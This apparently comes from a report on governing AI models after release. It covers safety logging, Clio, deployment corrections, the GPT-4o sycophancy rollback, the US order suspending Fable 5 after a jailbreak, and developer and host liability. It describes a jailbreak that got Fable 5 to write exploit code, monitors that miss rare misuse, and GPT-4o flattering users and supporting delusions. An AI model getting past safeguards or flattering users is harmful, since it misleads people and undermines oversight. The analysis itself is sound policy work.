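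Developers try to limit the exposure by deleting most data after a set time. In 2025, OpenAI kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Anthropic's consumer rules that year allowed it to keep conversations that broke its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years. A score takes up little space and reveals less about the user than the text does, but without the text an investigator is unlikely to discover that the classifier was wrong.

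Courts can also override a developer's deletion rules. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times'* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. Logs that a developer keeps for safety can become evidence in a dispute unrelated to safety.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. The order in the *New York Times* case didn't cover OpenAI's customers with such agreements, since there was nothing to preserve. A classifier can still check their messages as they pass through. But if it misses something, the developer can't go back and look, and an investigation into several weeks of activity may have no records to use. The customer can keep its own logs, though it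 would have to notice the problem and be willing to share them.

Developers can also analyse conversations in aggregate, without having employees read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) describe such a system in *Clio*. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. The system then discards groups that are too small, and analysts read only descriptions such as "help with job applications". Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, in which each conversation looked harmless on its own. It also found that its classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking about fights in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

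Clio discards small groups to stop analysts from recognising one person's unusual problem, but this can also hide a crime that only one person is committing. Clio is therefore much better at finding common patterns, such as spam from hundreds of accounts, than misuse that occurs once in a million conversations. Anthropic also excluded some accounts from the analysis, including organisations with zero-retention agreements.

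In August 2026, OpenAI announced its own attempt to reduce the conflict, called Private Safety Processing. It is meant to detect misuse while protecting customer data and sensitive conversations from exposure, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). How well any such system protects privacy depends largely on when a person may open a conversation. In the worked example, staff could open about a million harmless conversations a day if a flag from the classifier were enough. If the second review also had to confirm the flag, and its errors really were independent of the classifier's, the number would fall to about a thousand.

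## How is a released model changed, restricted or withdrawn?

When Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 accounts, it stopped particular customers without changing the model. If the fault lies in the model, or if too many people misuse it to ban them one by one, the developer has to change what the model does or who can use it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the way companies respond to cyberattacks and sorts such measures into five classes: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. It mentions rollback only in passing, but developers have since used rollback on its own often enough to list it separately.

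These are the main corrections, from mildest to strongest. Speeds given with a named case are on record. The others are rough estimates that assume the developer prepared the measure in advance.

| Correction | Speed | Cost to users and operators |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | Hours for instructions (GPT-4o); up to about two weeks for a newly trained filter (Fable 5) | Some harmless requests fail, and products may answer differently without warning |
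| Limits on use | Hours | Heavy users have to wait, and long automated tasks stop partway |
| Switching off a feature | Hours | Products that need the feature break, while others carry on |
| Narrowing who has access | Hours with a list of approved customers, much longer without one | Approved customers notice little, and everyone else loses the model |
| Rollback | About a day (GPT-4o) | Users lose the update's improvements along with its faults |
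| Full withdrawal | Hours (Fable 5) | Every product built on the model stops, unless the operator has a fallback |

### From new instructions to shutdown

A developer's standing instructions are included in every conversation, so changes to them take effect with the next request and don't require retraining the model. The model may not follow them reliably, though, whereas a filter works independently of the model.

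Limits on use reduce the scale of a problem without changing what the model can do. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, people build long-running agents on the model, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country. The developer then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. The lower limit would slow a propaganda campaign, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer could still get it.

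A developer can switch off one feature without withdrawing the whole model. If OpenAI's dots began buying the wrong things, the company could disable payments and leave the rest of the agent running. A developer can also stop customers from fine-tuning a model or reduce how much text it can consider at once.

A developer can narrow access by blocking known offenders or by admitting only approved customers. An approved list is useful when nobody knows who the attackers are, but the developer must work out beforehand which customers to trust.

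Withdrawal can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it or deleting it. A developer may also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either by then. They worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into their work, because a shutdown could break applications, drive customers to a competitor and, in some industries, even lead to deaths.

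They therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks beforehand and to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model. For the airline, a fallback might be an older model or enough staff to answer the chat by hand. Governments can also force a withdrawal. The European Commission may do so under the AI Act, and Chinese authorities do so when they remove services. None of these measures works reliably on an open-weight model.

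### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

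OpenAI explained the fault on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. For this update, it had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

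OpenAI's tests before release had given little warning. Its automated evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on their impressions alone. It released the update because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

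The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used to train the model, so an update that had learned to please people would probably score well. The testers' unease seemed like weaker evidence, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act this fast partly because it both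 develops and operates ChatGPT and had a working earlier version to restore.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test results were good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testers' judgments and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference, so users who noticed the excessive praise had no easy way of knowing the cause.

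Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found OpenAI's first statement short on detail, but the company's longer account reminded him of a good post-mortem after a service outage (Willison, 2025). The longer account does not include an estimate of how many people the model's flattery harmed.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

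At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It disabled both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

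The concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its cloud hosts. S&P Global (2026) writes that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), declined in July to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

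After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This allowed Anthropic to restore the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was still unavailable when the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the shutdown, and promised to bring it back on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

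### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but a Canadian in Chicago is still a foreign national. A payment card issued in the United States doesn't prove that its owner is a citizen or permanent resident either.

Business customers made this harder. If an American airline had built Fable 5 into its help chat, Anthropic would have known the airline but not the passengers. Anthropic could have complied without a shutdown only if the airline had checked each passenger's status and Anthropic had trusted the result. Companies might build such a system given months of notice, but they couldn't do so on a Friday evening.

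Foreign customers lost the models too, and were less likely to regain access early. The approvals of 26 June went to US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for Glasswing partners abroad. Hospitals and banks outside the United States therefore learned that, over a weekend, a government they don't elect could cut off a tool they relied on, for reasons they might never see. They could switch to another Anthropic model, but the United States could impose the same requirement on that one.

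American companies with staff abroad had a similar problem. Legion LegalTech, a US firm with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, the firm claimed that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. This is a litigant's account of its own losses, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Still, the case shows how quickly an operator can come to depend on a new model, or at least plan its business around one.

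### Is access to a model an export?

US export controls usually cover goods, software and technical information sent abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

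Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that risk plausible, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

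The larger difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. Customers of Fable 5 never receive the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, provided the company transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

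The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model could still be an export because it might eventually transfer the technology through distillation. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat an export when the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code one.

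Commerce could argue instead that the models' answers are the exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Most answers contain no such instructions, so the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous ones. The letter also required a licence for the models themselves and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

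Legion had argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful or whether Commerce could do the same again.

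### The new filter and the undertakings

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of more than 99%. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

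The shutdown, the strongest correction, therefore ended with a new classifier, which is one of the mildest. The shutdown may still have been necessary, because the classifier took time to train and people could have used the technique in the meantime. But Anthropic might have been able to stop the technique temporarily with a broader filter, though this would have caused even more false alarms.

Anthropic also made commitments, which Lutnick cited as grounds for lifting the controls. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the company agreed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It says it will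 also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

In June the government had learned of the jailbreak through a report by another company. If Anthropic keeps its promises, officials will hear of future ones from the developer, ideally with a repair under way. But they will still have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic has proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which rates four things:

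- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The eight include Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and another developer's model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

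### For and against the order

A government has good reason to want this kind of power. Anyone who knows a working jailbreak can use it immediately, and drafting a regulation with public consultation would take too long. Commerce acted three days after the release. It may also have had reason to keep some details private, since publishing the technique would have helped attackers copy it.

The administration also maintains that it tried a milder approach before issuing the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he is right, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic says that the evidence was verbal and that the jailbreak was narrow, essentially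 asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that recalling models whenever there was such a finding would halt nearly all new releases.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is correct. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which produced NIST's monitoring report, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic later wrote that researchers from the Center had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible if the Center found the safeguards strong but the remaining risk unacceptable. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing its assessment.

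The critics' best argument is about how the order was issued. No published rule specified what level of risk would trigger an order, the letter didn't explain the finding, and neither Anthropic nor its customers had a visible way to appeal except in court. Kessler confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter doesn't require such a review. The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

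The shutdown also hurt security. Glasswing's partners, who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, lost access to it for two weeks. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban hampered legitimate work.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, accepts that the dangers are real and that the government had to do something. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a broad release. By then, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball, who says he isn't writing on OpenAI's behalf, adds that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, and that they need many real users to learn which safeguards are too strict. The need to recover costs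 is a good reason for the regulator to decide quickly and explain what would satisfy it, though a weak one for leaving a dangerous model running.

The government could have stopped the model just as quickly on 12 June without most of the secrecy. Commerce could have issued a temporary order, given Anthropic the technical evidence the same day, and published a summary once the company had blocked the technique. An independent body could have reviewed the order within a week or two.

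### Proposals for a power in law

Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. In the autumn it circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that the judge could suspend a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department or agency could order a suspension.

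Based on Anthropic's description of the June jailbreak, a judge would almost certainly have refused. Based on Sacks's description, the judge might have agreed, though Commerce would have had to connect the jailbreak to an attack of that size. The draft would provide the criteria and the hearing that the June order lacked. It would also require Commerce to meet a very high standard before acting against the company that wrote the draft.

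The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Companies with the largest systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

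The June method is still available. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on advanced AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no published threshold defines cooperation.

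## Who is responsible: developer, cloud host, operator or user?

The Commerce Department could send its June order to Anthropic alone because the company controlled both models. Most AI product failures are smaller and involve several companies that share control.

Suppose a customer of a European bank uploads a roofer's invoice and tells the assistant in the bank's app to "pay Meyer". A software firm built this agent for the bank, using a frontier model it rents through a cloud host. The customer has two saved recipients called Meyer, the roofer and a former landlord. The agent picks the landlord and sends him €8,400. The bank had allowed it to make payments below €10,000 without asking. Three days earlier, the software firm had switched to a new version of the model. With the old version, the agent had usually asked which Meyer the customer meant.

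### Who could have seen or stopped the payment?

The customer could have caught the mistake only if the app had shown the recipient's details before the payment. The bank has a record of the transfer, but it looks like any other valid transfer until the customer complains. The software firm has the most useful evidence. Its logs contain the request, the invoice text and the account number the agent passed to the payment software, and the firm knows when it changed the model.

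The host and the developer had little chance of noticing, because their classifiers are designed to detect misuse and paying a roofer isn't suspicious. A regulator would probably know even less. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that governments lacked the power to obtain routine information on which companies build on which models, and that hosts were reluctant to share it because of concerns about competition and privacy. The paper points out that card companies already give Britain's statistics office anonymised payment data.

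The bank could have prevented the error most cheaply, by making the customer confirm each new payment. The software firm could have added a few lines of ordinary code to compare the account number on the invoice with the recipient's. It could also have tested the new model version on old payment requests before switching to it. The host and developer could have cut off the firm's access, but they had no reason to. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to consider restricting what their AI systems may do and to have a way to disable autonomous functions.

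### What cloud hosts keep and pass on

Monitoring by the host matters more if a thief steals the software firm's access key and uses the model to plan a cyberattack. The records available to investigators depend on the model and the host. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes what AWS, Amazon's cloud company, stores when customers use models through its Bedrock service. Microsoft and Google Cloud publish similar accounts. Claude is an exception on Microsoft's Foundry platform because Anthropic runs it there itself, even on Microsoft's computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

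| Model and host | What the monitoring system stores by default | Who may read flagged content | Does the developer receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Review is automated | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody | No |
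| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft employees | No |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Flagged content, and all traffic for the Fable models | Anthropic | Yes, because it runs the model |
| Google's own models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google employees | Google is the developer |

Some customers can avoid these defaults. Microsoft doesn't store prompts for human review if it has approved a customer for modified monitoring. Google's ordinary prompt logging doesn't apply to customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement. A large bank may well have one of these arrangements, so investigators could have fewer records from the bank than from a small firm.

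If the host finds misuse, it contacts the account holder. Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. AWS also emails the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't respond. In the example, the account belongs to the software firm, so the bank would learn of the theft only if the firm passed on the warning.

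Hosts and developers also disagree with customers about who should see customers' data. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted to use it had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that model developers had never seen such data from earlier models on Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change removed the reason for using Bedrock, which companies had valued as a neutral intermediary between themselves and developers. Healthcare users asked whether they would need a separate privacy agreement with Anthropic before sending patients' data.

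By October, AWS staff were doing the review and Anthropic no longer received the content, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. Customers can refuse to have their data stored, but AWS then blocks their requests to Fable. Anthropic still decides which customers may use its models without data retention.

Anthropic also announced a different arrangement for companies on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches them for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and its partners included a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends its warnings to OpenAI instead. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention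 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it.

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention for "their own internal business applications", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The bank's assistant serves the public, so it might not qualify.

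### What the developer's contract requires

Contracts put much of the responsibility on whoever rents the model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users that the model's factual statements may be false, and it is responsible for everything that happens under its account. In the example, these duties fall on the software firm. The bank has them only if it agreed to them in its own contract with the firm.

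Anthropic's usage policy adds requirements for high-risk uses. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the 2025 version requires human oversight of financial applications if their outputs go to consumers. If moving money counts as a financial application, letting the assistant send €8,400 without confirmation may have broken the policy.

The firm could recover little from Anthropic under these terms. Anthropic supplies its services "as is", excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the new model version misdirected 1,000 payments averaging €4,000 and none of the money came back, the firm would lose €4 million. If it had paid Anthropic €300,000 that year, it could recover at most 7.5% of the loss, and only after showing that Anthropic was liable.

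Anthropic promises to defend its customers only against other people's intellectual property claims. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims relating to data that the customer or its users supplied, and the limit on liability doesn't apply to this duty. The roofer's invoice is such data, so if the bank sued Anthropic directly, Anthropic might ask the software firm to cover the cost.

A developer can argue that it sells a general tool and that the price doesn't include insurance for every payment made with it. The software firm decided to connect the model to bank accounts and can test the combination. But it can't inspect the model or discover every change between versions, and a small firm has little power to negotiate. The contract's limits also bind only the companies that signed it, not the bank's customer.

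### Legal roles in the EU

The AI Act assigns duties according to what each company does. The developer is the provider of the model. A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name is the provider of the system. A company or public body that uses a system in its work is the deployer, but a person who uses one privately is not. The Act has no separate category for cloud hosts.

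If the software firm sells the assistant under its own brand, the firm is the provider of the system and the bank is the deployer. If the bank ordered the assistant and runs it under its own name, the bank is probably both provider and deployer. In either case, the developer keeps its duties for the model and the system's provider must ensure that the system complies, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

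The developer must also give those who build on its model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, instructions for integration and details of its training data. The developer must supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. Some open-source models are exempt, unless they are systemic-risk models. Such documents would help the software firm connect the new version correctly, but the firm wouldn't necessarily learn from them that the model had become less likely to ask which Meyer a customer meant.

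Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original has one trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the software firm trains it further on 50 million tokens of banking conversations, it uses about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one millionth of the original computation. The firm would need to train it on almost 17 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold.

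According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't estimate how much computation the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The company's 3 × 10^20 FLOP is far below both. A company that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the extra safety duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

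The one-third test spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers. But it measures how much training a company did, regardless of what the training changed. Brief fine-tuning could teach an agent to stop asking for confirmation, which matters far more to a bank's customers than the amount of computation. The system's provider still has to deal with that risk, but the change doesn't make it a provider of the model. The EU's Court of Justice could also interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

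The AI Act wouldn't require anyone to report the single payment. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of these covers events such as deaths and serious harm to property. The duty to report incidents involving AI systems applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, but not an assistant that only makes payments.

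The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the bank to report major computer incidents to its financial supervisor, and an error that misdirected thousands of payments might count. DORA also requires the bank's contracts with its technology suppliers to include help during an incident. Because the report would go to the supervisor, the developer might not hear about the error unless the bank or the software firm told it.

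### Service providers in China

China's rules for public generative AI use one broad role, the service provider, which includes companies that offer a model through an API. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), an article by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal on how foreign companies can use large models in China, explains that several companies in a chain can have duties. A company that builds a model into a service for the public may be responsible for that service even if the developer has already filed the model with the authorities. It also can't use its terms to pass all the risk of harmful content to users.

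A bank in China could be responsible for what its assistant tells the public even if it rented the entire system. The position of the software firm that rents it out is less clear, because the rules don't define "the public" and lawyers disagree about whether they cover services sold only to businesses. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says a supplier can more easily argue for an exemption if it serves a few selected customers who use the model internally. That argument is weaker if one of those customers puts the model into an app for the public.

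A national standard for customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. It calls for companies to pass disputes about money to a person, along with the earlier conversation, so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. The standard is voluntary, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal expect it to influence how complaints and consumer disputes turn out. It would help a customer who had already lost money, but it wouldn't necessarily make the bank ask before paying.

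### Who pays?

In Europe, the customer can go to the bank first. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and correct one that it carried out wrongly. The bank could argue that "pay Meyer" authorised a payment to either the roofer or the landlord, but this argument looks weak because the invoice showed the roofer's account number. After refunding the customer, the bank can try to recover the money from the landlord or the software firm.

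Operators have had little success blaming their chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal heard that the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

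The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, so the injured person could claim against the developer of a defective AI model as well as the firm that built it into its software. Neither can exclude this liability by contract.

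Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

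None of this would help the bank's customer, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The directive would matter more if a pharmacy used the same model in its chat and a customer took a harmful dose on the model's advice. Even then, the pharmacy's supplier could argue that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or simply wrong information.

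The United States has no general law that assigns roles as the AI Act does, so contracts and liability law settle most disputes. The best-known suits over chatbots concern suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

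The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and had contributed to his suicide. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Because OpenAI was both developer and operator, it couldn't shift responsibility to another company. These cases concern deaths and injuries. American product liability law usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so the cases would be of limited use to someone whose bank sent money to the wrong person.

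### When control is shared

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if whoever could have prevented the harm had to answer for it. This rule works fairly well for the payment to Meyer, since the bank set the €10,000 limit and the software firm changed the model without testing how it handled ambiguous names. The rule is also straightforward to apply to Claude on Foundry. Microsoft sells access and may own the computers, but it states that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data.

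The rule is less clear for Fable on Bedrock. Anthropic requires human review, AWS carries it out, and the customer decides whether to accept it. If an AWS reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning about the thief, Anthropic can't correct the mistake because it never receives the conversation. It would be reasonable to hold Anthropic responsible for the model and the review requirement, and AWS for the review itself. But the bank may not know which company to ask. Google Cloud, for example, offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the software firm chooses between them.

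Anthropic's new system for companies gives the customer more control and more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they will have to deal with the alerts themselves. A bank's staff may be better than Anthropic's at recognising a stolen key, because they know who normally uses it. But if a customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert goes to the organisation they run. Anthropic can still block requests as they arrive and withdraw the arrangement.

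Tying responsibility to control can also reward companies for giving up control. A host that stores nothing can say that it could not have detected the thief, and a bank that removes the confirmation step can say that the agent made the choice. A better test would also count control that a company could reasonably have kept. The bank would fail this test because it could easily have kept the confirmation step. A host that stored nothing at the customer's request would have a better defence, since privacy is a legitimate reason to store less data.

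Who bears the final cost may still depend more on contracts than on who had control. If the bank refunds the €4 million and recovers it from the software firm, the firm can claim no more than €300,000 from the developer, even if the new model version largely caused the loss. A small firm might go bankrupt before repaying the bank, leaving the bank with most of the loss.

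## What does the European Union require after release?

The EU's AI Act gives developers duties towards public authorities that they cannot escape by contract, though a contract can limit what they owe a software firm. For systemic-risk models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, these duties continue after release. The European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

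### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

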